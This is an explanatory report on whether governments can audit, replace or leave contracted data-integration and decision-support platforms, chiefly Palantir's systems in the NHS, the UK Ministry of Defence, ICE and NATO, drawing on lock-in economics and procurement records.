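# Can governments audit, replace or do without the AI systems they hire to make sense of the world?

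## What is a contracted sensemaking system, and what does it mean to depend on one?

A sensemaking system is software that combines data from many sources and shows officials what is happening, what matters and often what to do. Armies use such systems to follow a battle, police forces to connect people with vehicles and addresses, and health services to see which hospital beds are free. Some governments have built their own, but many now hire them from private companies, which run and update the software and send engineers to keep it working. An agency that hires one gets from a supplier part of what officials call situational awareness, its current picture of the events that bear on its decisions.

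### From the screen to the supplier

The discharge team at North Tees and Hartlepool, a hospital trust in north-east England, uses a system of this kind, called OPTICA. When Joe Talora, a correspondent for the health service journal HSJ, visited in 2024, he saw control-room screens showing, in near real time, who was in the hospital and what still had to happen before they could leave. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* describes bed-status reports for managers and a tracking list of patients who no longer need a hospital bed or who have discharge tasks outstanding. Redacted screenshots from NHS England (2025) show that a related product, Timely Care Hub, has views named Bed View, Board Round and Bed Meeting. From the ward-round views, a user can open one patient's tasks, diagnosis history and test results.

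Five layers lie behind a screen like this, and different organisations supply and control them.

| Layer | For the discharge screen | Who supplies it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Patient records, and tasks that ward staff type in | The hospital | The hospital |
| Integration and ontology | Joins the records into patients, beds and tasks | Palantir, with a data model that the NHS owns | Divided between the two |
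| AI models | Little or nothing; other products use them more | The platform company or another developer | Depends on the contract |
| Applications | The tracking list and the bed reports | NHS staff, building on Palantir's platform | The NHS, while the platform runs |
| Engineers | Keep the platform running and change it | Palantir and its partners | The supplier employs them; the NHS grants access |

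The data start in the trust's electronic patient record. Talora lists demographic details, covid-19 status and whether the patient still meets the criteria for staying, and says OPTICA held no clinical data when he saw it. UKAuthority's *NHS England reports early benefits from data systems* also lists laboratory and social care systems as sources. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform explained* says each NHS organisation is the legal controller of the data in its own copy of the platform. Its *Timely Care Hub* (2025), the template for local privacy assessments of that tool, states that the national body has no access to the local data.

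These records come from systems that nobody designed to work together. A data integration platform connects them so that staff can search and analyse them as one. Here the platform is Foundry, made by Palantir, an American company that has worked closely with US intelligence agencies since it was founded in 2003. Foundry relies on an ontology, a model of the world that lists the kinds of object the platform recognises (patient, bed, task) and the links between them. The ontology limits what planners can see. If it has a category for "waiting for transport" but none for "lift broken at the patient's home", planners will not see a count of the second reason, even if nurses write it in their notes every day.

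AI models may then work on the joined data. The discharge screen seems to need few of them, since its published descriptions mention lists, statuses and trends. Other health products use more AI, and Medact, a campaign group of health workers, lists examples such as AI discharge summaries and, at the concept stage, clinical letters written by a language model. Military systems rely more on AI models. NATO's version of Maven, a Palantir system for commanders, is meant to bring in new models from across the alliance, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, an announcement by NCIA, NATO's technology agency. The platform can therefore run models made by other companies.

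The customer can also build part of the system. OPTICA began as an idea of the trust's head of patient flow, and the trust developed it on Foundry with an NHS support unit. Although the NHS designed the part that planners look at, moving it to another platform would presumably still mean rebuilding much of it, because its data on patients, beds and tasks comes from the layer below.

The engineers are the easiest layer to miss because they do not appear in any diagram of the software. A consortium supplies the NHS platform. NHS England's *Procurement* lists Palantir as its leader, with the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar and the NHS's own support unit, NECS. Their staff need access to do their work. In May 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* (Horton, 2026) described an agreement to create an administrator role that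 would let outside contractors see identifiable patient data in the area that holds records before software removes the identities.

The German armed forces have treated this as a reason not to buy. Biselli and Kurz (2026) report in *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum called it inconceivable to give industry staff access to the national data. He pointed to NATO, where he said Palantir employees operate and maintain Maven. Biselli and Kurz also cite a documentary film in which the police in the German state of Hesse have desks for Palantir's staff.

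### Why owning the data is not enough

Governments usually answer worries about dependence by pointing out that they own the data. Health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in July 2025 that the NHS also keeps the intellectual property in everything it funds or develops on the platform, including data models and ontologies (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2025). Each side keeps what it owned before the agreement. Palantir may not market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or train an AI model on it, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*.

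These are substantial protections against misuse of the data, but they do less to secure the picture built from it. For example, a hospital's records may contain a discharge time, a cleaning request and a bed number. To show which beds are free, software has to combine these using a rule, and run that rule every few minutes on fresh data. If the hospital left its supplier and took a full copy of its records, it would have the discharge times and cleaning requests, but no list of free beds until somebody rebuilt the rule and the software that runs it.

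The dispute over how much of the system the NHS controls centres on its Canonical Data Model, the shared set of definitions that other systems are supposed to connect to. medConfidential's *Critical Intellectual Property of the NHS Canonical Data Model* reports that the published files direct users to a Palantir web address and to paths inside a Palantir-named ontology. This is good evidence of where the model runs today, but it does not prove that nobody else could run it. The blogger olizilla (2025), in *The Canonical Data Model and the FDP*, grants that another company could in theory build the same interface, but notes that Palantir's tools generated it and questions the value of owning a custom interface to somebody else's proprietary product. Whether another company could run the model affects the risk of lock-in, a state in which leaving costs so much that the customer stays even when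 a better offer exists.

Palantir told the journalists that technological sovereignty should depend on who controls the data, the decisions and the mission, and not merely on the nationality of the software's supplier. The point about nationality is fair, since an agency could depend just as heavily on a domestic company. But Palantir's criteria leave out the layers between the data and the decisions, and an official who is free to make any decision may still have only one list to choose from.

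### Audit, replace, do without

The best measure of an agency's dependence on a system is what the agency could still do if it came to distrust the system or lost it. An agency audits a system by having someone other than the supplier examine whether the system does what the supplier claims and what errors it makes. It replaces the system by moving the same work to another supplier, or to the government's own software, without losing the function. It does without the system by continuing the essential work with a simpler fallback method when the system is unavailable. An agency may be able to do one of these things but not the others.

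The NHS can partly audit its data platform. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform infrastructure* explains that a separate company, IQVIA, supplies a tool that lets each organisation see and check every flow of data into the platform. Because Palantir does not make the tool, the check has some independence. But it covers only inputs, so a hospital can know exactly which records went in and still not know how often the platform wrongly lists a patient as ready to go home. A log of data flows also doesn't make it easier to bring in a second supplier.

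NATO has kept open the option of replacing the products it uses for air command. It gave contracts to three companies, Anduril, Palantir and Athea, for the first phase of a new platform, and each will install its product on NATO's premises for testing against operational requirements. The design uses open standards, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*. If one product performs poorly, NATO should have others to turn to. Having alternatives does not show that air commanders could manage without any such platform, and NCIA justifies buying one by the speed that modern operations demand.

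A government can sometimes do without a system that it can neither audit nor replace. The operating theatre team at Hillingdon Hospitals used to update and check its lists by hand, which took two to three hours a day, according to a quotation in NHS England's *Testimonials*. NHS England prints this as praise for the software that took over the job, but it also shows roughly what going back would take. The team would need two or three hours a day and people who still knew the old method, but neither Palantir's code nor a rival product. Doing without will be much harder elsewhere. The UK Ministry of Defence buys Palantir software to support "live operational decision making", according to its contract notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), and a commander in the middle of an operation may not have three hours to do the work by hand.

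### Why governments buy

Speed is the reason officials give most readily. NATO took six months to buy its Maven system, which NCIA counts among the fastest procurements in the alliance's history. France instead tried to develop a sovereign rival to Palantir through its Artemis programme, which has been delayed for years and may only now be nearing operational use, according to *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, a newsletter article from The Wald Brief. The comparison is imperfect because NATO bought a finished product, while France was paying for development and will have a system of its own if Artemis works. NATO's six months also covers only the purchase, not the time before commanders could rely on the system. Still, a minister facing a crisis this year has little use for a system that will take several years to arrive.

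Engineers are scarce too. A 150-person team built the NHS platform, starting from core software that Palantir had already written. A government that wanted to write the core as well would have to hire and keep more people with the same skills. Tom Bartlett, who led the team, writes in Computer Weekly that the case for continuing with the platform is strong. He is defending his own work, but he also knows better than most what the alternative would involve.

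Governments are also drawn to products that have already worked for somebody else. In *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, the British government stressed that it and Palantir would develop capabilities "already tested in Ukraine". It also promised up to £1.5 billion of investment by Palantir and up to 350 jobs, which are reasons to sign but not evidence of how good the software is.

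Users often like what they get. Staff at North Tees used to rely on paper, spreadsheets and telephone calls, and walked to the wards to collect information that now appears in the control room as soon as a nurse enters it. The team also used the data to show that patients were staying because nobody could look after them at home overnight, and the local authority commissioned a service to do so. NHS England reports that after hospitals introduced OPTICA, average delays fell by 14.9% among patients staying more than seven days. This figure only compares delays before and after, so other changes at the same hospitals may account for some of the fall. Most of these gains are reasons to have a sensemaking system of some kind, whether it comes from the current supplier, a different one or the state itself.

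By May 2026, 170 hospital trusts had signed up to the NHS platform, according to NHS England's *Information for acute trusts*.

### How much Europe has bought

The broadest count of such contracts in Europe, published in October 2026, covers only Palantir. Journalists from 18 countries, led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, found that at least eleven European countries had signed national contracts with the company, worth at least €1.4 billion in total. The armed forces use its software in eight of those countries and the national police in five, according to VSquare's *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir* (2026).

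The reporters surveyed governments that had dealings with Palantir, sent them questions, searched public sources and in some cases made freedom of information requests. *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026), the British version of the article, defines "national governments" as ministries, armed forces and national police forces, so a contract with a regional force such as the Hesse police would not by itself put a country among the eleven. Both numbers are minimums because Palantir does not disclose its European customers. The missing contracts may be important, since Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, told shareholders in the summer of 2026 that it supports "clandestine institutions" in Europe. He also said that without its products the continent would have rampant terrorism and results ten times worse, a claim outsiders cannot test while the customers are secret.

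VSquare's headline presents the €1.4 billion as government spending, but Brommersma and Cadwalladr describe it as the value of contracts that Palantir holds, which can differ a good deal from the amount spent. For example, the NHS platform contract is worth £330 million over seven years, and by March 2026 the health service had paid Palantir about £198 million for the platform, according to figures that The Nerve, the British partner in the investigation, obtained through freedom of information requests.

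Brommersma and Cadwalladr put Palantir's UK contracts at nearly £1 billion, roughly four-fifths of the European total if both sums cover the same agreements. Euronews (2026) reported that Spain's government signed for €16.5 million in 2023. Contract value is a poor guide to dependence, since a small contract can support a function that an agency cannot interrupt. It is a better guide to bargaining power. Palantir expects more than $8 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Grasso (2026) in *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services*, so losing a customer of Spain's size would barely affect the company.

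## Why are these systems hard to leave?

Small customers have little power over a large supplier, but a big customer can be just as weak if leaving would be too hard. Leaving gets harder the longer an agency uses a system, in large part because its own staff connect data to it, write rules for it and learn its interface.

### How lock-in arises

A switching cost is everything a customer must spend, lose or risk to change supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces these costs to investments a customer has made for one seller and would have to make again for another. These investments can include equipment and the time people spend learning a product.

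In their simplest model, two companies compete to serve one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either company c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier in between costs the customer s. In the second period the rival will offer a price of c₂, so the current supplier can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. Both companies foresee this, so they bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s to win the customer. The customer gets a discount of s in the first period and pays it back in the second, so it pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as if changing supplier were free.

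Customers can therefore be locked in without paying more overall, as long as companies compete hard at the start and the early discount matches the later premium. Farrell and Klemperer think this seldom happens. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) adds that switching costs raise companies' profits in most theoretical models, though he found little convincing evidence from real markets. He expects the pattern of low early prices and high later ones to be clearest where sellers negotiate each price individually, as they do with governments.

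The economist Oliver Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a buyer who chose among many bidders for a contract can end up negotiating with very few at renewal, because of investments that are worth little with any other supplier. Training staff to use one supplier's software is an investment of this kind, while buying laptops that run anybody's software is not. Some of these investments build up unplanned as people learn on the job. For example, a supplier's engineers may find out which hospital sends its records late, and a new company would have to learn this again. Williamson also notes that a buyer can ask for a design that needs less of this specialized investment, though it would lose some performance.

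Contracts offer limited protection because nobody can write down every future need. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem using private prisons. The government can specify a basic service, but the prison's owner decides on anything the contract leaves out. The owner can hire cheaper guards without breaking the contract, while a government that wants something better has to negotiate and pay. A software supplier is in a similar position under a subscription because it owns the platform. An army may sign for a system that tracks vehicles and discover two years later that it also needs to track small drones. If the contract does not cover drones, the price of adding them will depend on whether the army has an alternative. In the same model, however, private owners have stronger reasons than government employees to come up with improvements.

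### What an agency can take with it

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) sets out unusually plainly what leaving would involve. It announced a three-year agreement with Palantir worth £240.6 million, awarded without competition. The ministry wrote that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the underlying data architecture, having the new system accredited at the required security levels and retraining staff. It also expected to lose some ability to work with allies that use Palantir. The ministry had to justify the award in law, so it had a reason to stress the difficulties, and it gave no estimate of their cost. But they are the difficulties one would expect from examining each part of such a system.

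| Part of the system | Who typically owns it under a subscription | What happens when the agency leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The agency | It exports as ordinary files |
| Cleaning rules | Often the agency, if it paid for them | Engineers rewrite and test them in new tools |
| Ontology | The contract settles who owns the definitions; the supplier owns the software that runs them | The definitions copy easily, but their connections to live data do not |
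| Access permissions | The agency decides them | Security staff set them up again and check them |
| Custom applications | Often the agency owns the design and the supplier owns the components | Developers rebuild them |
| Staff habits | Nobody | Staff retrain and work more slowly for a while |
| Accreditation | Nobody; it covers one system in one setting | The new system needs its own approval |

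Getting the raw data back is the easy part of leaving one of these systems. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses Palantir software to manage its investigations. According to ICE's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) and Investigative Analytics (IA) System Modernization*, a notice from January 2026, the agency owns all the transactional data and can get back the information it supplied at no extra cost. In the same notice, ICE announced that it would still buy the new system from Palantir without competition.

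A government that leaves one of these systems leaves behind the rules that clean its data, as well as rules like the one that lists a hospital's free beds. For example, one police database may write 3 April 1971 as 3/4/1971, while another uses the same figures for 4 March. A police force that leaves can export the dates already corrected, but it needs a new rule to correct the dates in later records.

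Even a system with a short ontology can be hard to replace. ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) lists six types of subject in the agency's version of Gotham, Palantir's software for investigations: person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft, business and thing. The list is easy to copy, but a replacement would also have to reproduce the searches, links and reports that depend on it. ICE found other companies with experience running case-management systems, but none could maintain this one, because Palantir owned the source code and did not let resellers or partners use it.

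Permissions need the same care, since a mistake can expose an informant. ICE wants its new system to control access by role and by individual case. An exported file can carry a label such as "this team only", but another platform will not enforce it until somebody translates the label into that platform's settings and tests the result.

Some older evidence on custom applications comes from *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997). It found that the main costs of changing computer supplier came from operating systems and application software, and that customers partly chose their own dependence through everyday decisions, such as how their programmers wrote code. ICE appears to be making one such decision well. It plans to store its law enforcement data with Apache Iceberg and Trino, two open-source tools that other companies can also use, according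 to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. That should make the data easier to move, but not the applications that run on top of it.

### What the cost of leaving does to the price

The cost of leaving lets the current supplier charge more than a rival would for an equally good system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry expects to need a sensemaking system for seven more years and a rival offers one for £30 million a year. Leaving the current supplier would cost £60 million for rebuilding, accreditation, retraining and a period of running both systems. Spread over seven years, that is about £8.6 million a year, so the current supplier can charge up to about £38.6 million a year before switching would save the ministry money.

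| Situation (all figures invented) | Most the supplier can charge above the rival, per year |
|---|---|
| Leaving costs £60m, seven years of use remain | £8.6m |
| Leaving costs £30m | £4.3m |
| Leaving costs £60m, and the ministry values control at £3m a year | £5.6m |
| Leaving costs £30m, and the ministry values control at £3m a year | £1.3m |
| Leaving costs £60m, three years of use remain | £20m |

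Better export terms, or AI tools that make rebuilding cheaper, could halve the cost of leaving, which would also halve the premium the supplier can charge. The ministry would gain even if it never left, because the supplier would have to charge less to keep it.

Control here means being able to inspect or change the system without the supplier's consent, and the example assumes that the rival would allow this. A ministry that would pay £3 million a year for control will leave at a lower premium. One that values it at more than £8.6 million a year should leave even if both companies charge the same.

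The last row matters for governments that renew their contracts every few years. A ministry that looks only at the next three-year contract has to recover the whole £60 million in that time, so leaving will seem much worse to it than to a ministry that looks seven years ahead.

These figures are ceilings, so the actual premium may be lower. If the two sides split the £60 million evenly, as Hart and colleagues assume for renegotiations in their model, the premium would be about £4.3 million a year. Interest at 5% a year would raise the ceiling from £8.6 million to about £10.4 million a year. A one-in-ten chance that the move fails and costs another £100 million would add £10 million to the expected cost of leaving, which would raise the original £8.6 million ceiling by about £1.4 million a year.

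The way a government compares bids can also affect what it pays. In the 1970s, US agencies complained that the General Services Administration, which supervised large computer purchases, ignored the cost of converting to a new supplier. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that ignoring this cost can save money. If the ministry in the example commits to accepting the lowest bid, without adding the £60 million cost of switching to the rival's price, the current supplier must match the rival or lose the contract. The risk is that the rival can do the work for less and wins. If it wins by £1 million a year, the ministry will spend £60 million on switching to save £7 million. Their model therefore favours the policy when most agencies already use the cheaper producer, and counts against it when most are tied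 to the more expensive one.

### How the cost builds up before anyone decides

A minister would probably think hard about a proposal to take on £60 million of exit costs, but such a proposal is rarely needed because the costs can build up in steps that may each be sensible on their own. In another invented example, one team tries the software and takes on an exit cost of £500,000. Ten more teams join, and the cost rises to £8 million. Accreditation for a classified network and new links to allied forces then raise it to £60 million.

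Palantir has described a one-month pilot that starts with several weeks of preparation, in which the company invests heavily. One aim is to see whether its Foundry platform can build a data asset that will "scale to other teams". Pilots like this let buyers see the product working on their own data before they pay much for it, but they also begin the investment that another supplier would have to repeat.

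Emergencies speed this up. The MP Chi Onwurah (2026) points out in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* that Palantir supplied services to British public bodies for a nominal £1 during the pandemic, before it signed much larger deals, including the NHS platform contract. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, a low initial price compensates the customer for high prices later, but only because competition forces the supplier to offer a discount equal to the full value of the lock-in. An agency that accepts a nearly free service in a crisis, with no other bidder, may save £1 million at first and later pay many times that in higher prices.

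Extensions can then be made by direct award, which the UK government's *Direct award* guidance defines as a contract placed with a chosen supplier without a competitive tender. The Ministry of Defence bought its first enterprise agreement with Palantir this way. The ministry's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023) put it at £75 million for three years from December 2022, covering the ministry's demand at all security classifications. Palantir promised that any part of UK defence could get access to the software, in a press release reproduced in *Land and Expand*, an analysis by a former government procurement lawyer.

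When that agreement ended, the ministry relied on a rule that allows a contract to be awarded without competition if a new supplier's product would be incompatible with the existing one and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. In *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Luke Pollard (2026) defended the award as necessary to avoid interrupting critical capabilities. That may well have been true by then. But the more an agency has built on one company's technology, the easier the rule is to meet, so a first contract awarded without competition can create the legal grounds for the next.

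The lawyer blames the ministry for failing to prepare in 2022 for a competition three years later, and thinks Palantir behaved as any rational company would. The contract's table of contents lists an exit management plan, but the government has not published the plan. *Land and Expand* infers that any such plan was unworkable, and the ministry's own account of the difficulties supports this.

The second agreement is worth more than three times as much as the first and covers the same number of years. The published notices do not give a reason for the increase. Lock-in may have raised the price, or the ministry may be buying more software for more people. Separating these explanations would require the price of the same service in both periods.

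The UK government's *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* explains that British law also lets an authority give its existing supplier new contracts for similar work without another competition. The original contract must have been awarded through competition, and the new ones must be awarded within five years of it.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought ImmigrationOS, a $30 million prototype for tracking visa overstays and people with deportation orders, by modifying its existing case-management contract, according to Biometric Update. Palantir built it on the existing platform. ExecutiveGov reported that in September 2025 ICE paid to renew the licences and maintain the new system, again without competition, on the grounds that only Palantir could do it. To leave the platform now, ICE would have to replace both the case-management system and ImmigrationOS.

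### Telling lock-in from satisfaction

Customers also stay because they like what they have. A supplier that has worked with an agency for ten years may understand it better than any newcomer, and an agency that renews with a good supplier is doing its job. Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if nobody can describe a better one and put it in place at a net gain. If leaving would cost £60 million and save £50 million, the agency is right to stay, but the earlier decisions that let the cost reach £60 million may still have been wrong.

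ICE's reasoning in 2019 shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. The agency justified a $49.9 million award to Palantir partly by saying it had already spent a considerable sum customising the system. That money is gone whether ICE stays or leaves, so it is not in itself a reason to stay. The relevant figure is what ICE would have to spend again with another supplier. The agency did compare the costs of keeping the platform, buying another product and building its own, and that comparison would be much better evidence than the sum already spent.

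The best attempt to separate lock-in from satisfaction is Greenstein (1990), *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, which studied mainframe purchases by US federal agencies from 1972 to 1983. About 90% of private companies that used IBM stayed with it, but federal agencies left IBM unusually often. Many of those agencies had very old IBM machines with few compatible upgrades, so they faced a difficult conversion even if they bought from IBM again. Agencies that could move to a compatible IBM machine stayed about as often as other suppliers' customers did.

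This suggests that compatibility kept many customers in place, since both groups had the same brand of machine. It doesn't prove it, because a company that offers no upgrade gives its customers a reason to be dissatisfied, and agencies with very old machines may have differed in other ways. Greenstein thought that nobody could truly identify the degree of lock-in from purchasing records.

His method still suggests looking at cases where staying also requires a rebuild. ICE faced this in 2025. Its platform had only "Moderate" approval under FedRAMP, the US security scheme for cloud services, and needed "High". The agency also wanted a single new system for cases and analysis, with all the old data moved across. Palantir would have to do much of this work too, which should have reduced its advantage. ICE (2025) still expected to choose Palantir after more than fifty responses and a round of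 demonstrations, which is some evidence of quality.

But ICE's reasons also included Palantir's experience with the agency and a deadline of September 2026. Palantir offered to finish in 10 months, while other companies needed at least 18 to 24. ICE had held an industry day in June 2023 and asked companies for information in July 2024. If it had signed with a rival by September 2024, even a 24-month project would have met the deadline. By June 2025, only Palantir's timetable was short enough. ICE did not post notice of the purchase until January 2026, so even a 10-month project would have missed the deadline unless work had already begun. At least one competitor, Kaseware, protested the plan, but OrangeSlices AI's *Challengers Protest of DHS plans to sole source Investigative Case Management (ICM)* records that the protest was dismissed in July 2025.

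Prices would help show whether customers stay because they are locked in or because the product is good. If a supplier charges long-standing customers more than new ones for the same service, lock-in is a likely reason. New customers' choices would help too, because an agency with no system yet has little to rebuild. If such agencies keep picking the same company in open competitions, its product is probably good, although some may just want to use the same system as their allies.

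An agency can also produce its own evidence by giving a rival the same data and having the same staff use both systems for a few weeks. It should report how well each system does the job and how long the rival took to set up, which is part of the difficulty of switching. ICE saw demonstrations of rival products, but its 2025 notice gives only their delivery times and no scores.

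## What do health data platforms show about leaving a supplier?

ICE ran out of time to choose anyone but Palantir. The NHS in England reached a similar point in 2026, although it had bought its system through an open competition and had committed to only three years. The system is the Federated Data Platform, the national programme behind the discharge screen at North Tees and Hartlepool. By autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees wanted Palantir out, and ministers said they did not want to depend on any single supplier. The contract would have expired in early 2027, but the government extended it that November for two years.

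### From a £1 trial to a national platform

In February 2020 the government invited technology companies to Downing Street and asked what they could do about the coming pandemic. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, described the meeting in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said Palantir offered to combine the NHS's data free for three months, and charged £1 only because the NHS needed a payment on its system to set up the contract. He compared the offer to a magazine subscription that starts with a few free issues. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, objected that smaller companies cannot afford to give their work away.

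Larger deals followed. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that Foxglove, a legal campaign group, went to court over a £23 million deal for the pandemic data store, and that the government conceded.

NHS England invited bids for a permanent platform in January 2023. That June, before signing with a winner, it set up a 12-month contract worth £24.9 million to move critical pandemic products from Palantir's Foundry to the new platform (NHS England, 2023). The figure gives a rough idea of what the NHS expected a move to cost before most hospitals had joined, though it may include running the old service in the meantime. Palantir's consortium won with a platform that also runs on Foundry, so the NHS never found out whether £24.9 million would have paid for a change of supplier.

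The two sides signed the contract on 22 November 2023, and it formally began in March 2024. In its award notice, NHS England (2024) valued the contract at £182.2 million and forecast that it could rise to £330 million, the figure usually quoted for the full seven years. The NHS did not commit to either amount and pays for services as it uses them, so the bill grows as hospitals join. By March 2026 it had paid Palantir £198 million. If both sums count the same charges, that was already more than the £182.2 million, with almost a year of the initial term left.

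### What the NHS could take with it

NHS England has published a list of safeguards against lock-in. MPs questioned experts and officials about them in June 2026, and the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the answers. Much of the case against the safeguards comes from *A Plan for The Medium Goodbye to Palantir*, by the medical privacy campaigners medConfidential.

| Safeguard | What NHS England promises | How it looks in practice |
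|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Three years, then options to extend by two, one and one | The first term left too little time to buy a replacement |
| Separation from core systems | Patient record systems remain the main clinical record | Hospitals would keep their records but would have to rebuild the working lists drawn from them |
| Export | The NHS can take data out at any time, and the contract covers migration | Palantir agrees, but says the NHS would need a substitute for the connections between systems |
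| In-house skills | NHS staff run and build many of the products | NHS England's data director expects fewer digital staff after cuts |
| Solution Exchange, a marketplace for applications | Other suppliers can develop and share applications | medConfidential says only NHS bodies and Palantir can put products on the platform |

The most heated argument is about two tools that run on the platform. Cancer360 helps hospitals manage patients through cancer diagnosis and treatment, and OPTICA is the discharge tool. medConfidential claims that the NHS owns no intellectual property in Cancer360, that Palantir decides how and where it works, and that turning it off would break cancer pathways. But Preet Kaur Gill, the minister responsible at the time, told the health committee that the NHS does own the intellectual property in both tools and could take them to a new supplier.

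The contract, published as NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), distinguishes rights by where the work came from. One category covers licensed software and "background" rights that Palantir makes available to the NHS. The NHS owns what it commissions, so ownership of Cancer360 depends on whether the NHS commissioned it or Palantir developed it and offered it under licence. medConfidential cites no clause or order to support its claim, and Gill was speaking about the tools in general. NHS England could settle the question by publishing a list of the products and their owners.

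medConfidential's claim about OPTICA is narrower. It calls the tool "Palantir-only", which can be true even though the NHS designed it, if the NHS has nowhere else to run it.

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault. He said a hospital that moves to another can take the contents of its deposit box, but leaves behind some of the tools it used to build them. Mosley gave much the same account for Palantir, and added that the NHS's data is in open formats and the logic for processing it is written in common programming languages.

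The NHS would leave some knowledge behind if it changed supplier. Martin Wrigley, an MP who has spent 40 years designing such systems, told the health committee that the Palantir contract was the first he had seen with a provision on know-how, and that the know-how belongs entirely to Palantir. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who co-founded the Open Data Institute, said the supplier will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what they need to find out from their data. He wanted the NHS to capture more of that knowledge because taxpayers had paid for it. He also advised the NHS to get a warranty, before any new tender, that its data model contains none of the supplier's intellectual property.

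Even medConfidential accepts that the NHS could move off Palantir, and it quotes a former head of the programme and Palantir's own UK chief saying so. It wants the NHS to prepare for a move by requiring at least three competing cancer tools and barring any company from supplying both the platform and the products on it. Hospitals could then keep a familiar tool when the platform changed. The NHS would have to pay for and support several tools that do the same job, which may be worth it for cancer care but probably not for every minor product.

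Lock-in affects some parts of the NHS more than others. Hennessy said organisations that used to rely on spreadsheets and paper gain the most from Palantir's national platform, and he agreed that they are also the most at risk of getting stuck with it. Greater Manchester's integrated care board, the body that plans local services, has its own system, whose parts it can replace one at a time. According to Hennessy, this system can do anything the national platform does for a board, and it also includes records from family doctors. The city's hospitals do use the national platform, for example to run a single queue for diagnostic tests.

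### How good is the evidence of benefit?

Leaving would also interrupt any benefits the platform provides, so the harm depends on how large those benefits are. Rob Thompson, the government's chief digital officer for health, told MPs that the NHS would have to stop developing the current platform so that a new one could catch up, and that the benefits would stop as the NHS left.

Gill credited the platform with helping 100,000 patients have procedures, and an earlier minister had told Parliament that it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. The platform also received a green rating in July 2025, which only 14% of major government programmes achieved, according to NHS England. The rating means that the programme was on track, but it is weak evidence of whether patients were better off.

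Most of the performance figures are before-and-after comparisons, like the OPTICA figure for discharge delays. In June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables. Journalists and members of the public complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which published its findings in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. NHS England told the regulator that it had never claimed to show causation and that the new sentence was only meant to make this clearer. It then agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page, publish results for individual trusts and say on its website that it does not verify the case studies hospitals write. The regulator also said NHS England must ensure ministers describe the figures accurately.

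Some of the measures can improve without anyone being treated sooner. Hennessy pointed out that software can quickly find people on a waiting list who have died, had their treatment elsewhere or no longer need it. Removing them shortens the list, and staff will notice the difference, but the remaining patients may wait just as long. Hospitals can also find and remove these entries without a national platform.

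Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust that ran pilots of the platform, became the platform's best-known success story. In April 2026 journalists found that the pilot data were flawed, according to The BMJ's *Palantir*. Wrigley, citing the journal, told the health committee that the trust was measuring its progress against the period just after the pandemic. Hospitals were recovering then anyway, so almost any new software would look effective in that comparison.

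The evidence against the platform has similar problems. An MP on the health committee cited a *Financial Times* analysis in which about a third of trusts did worse after installing it. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and a trust may do fewer operations because of strikes or a closed operating theatre. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that the platform reliably improves hospitals' results.

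A stronger study would compare hospitals that joined early with similar ones that had not yet joined. NHS England told the regulator that this is difficult because trusts adopted the platform at different times. But the different dates could also help, since later joiners can serve as a comparison for earlier ones. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that the keenest or worst-equipped hospitals joined first.

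NHS England commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College only in February 2026, starting with OPTICA and a tool for inpatients. The final report is due in 2029. Ben Coleman, another MP on the committee, asked whether this timing meant that officials had already decided to keep Palantir. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, suspected that the award had just taken longer than planned, and NHS England denied having assumed anything. Ministers had to decide without the study, and they may also have to choose the next supplier without it. Early results on the two priority tools would be more useful to them than a complete report in 2029.

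### Why three months' notice was of little use

Under clause 4.1 of the agreement that NHS England published, the contract ends after its first term, in March 2027, unless the NHS gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants to extend. People on all sides have called this date a break clause, as if the NHS had to give notice to leave. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's data director, told MPs that he had to give notice by December if the NHS was not extending. Coleman's reading, that ministers could have left by doing nothing, fits the clause better.

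The contract's end date is also in some doubt. NHS England gave it as 15 February 2027 in the award notice but now says March. Ninety days before 15 February is 17 November 2026, and the government announced the extension one day earlier, on 16 November. The timing may be a coincidence.

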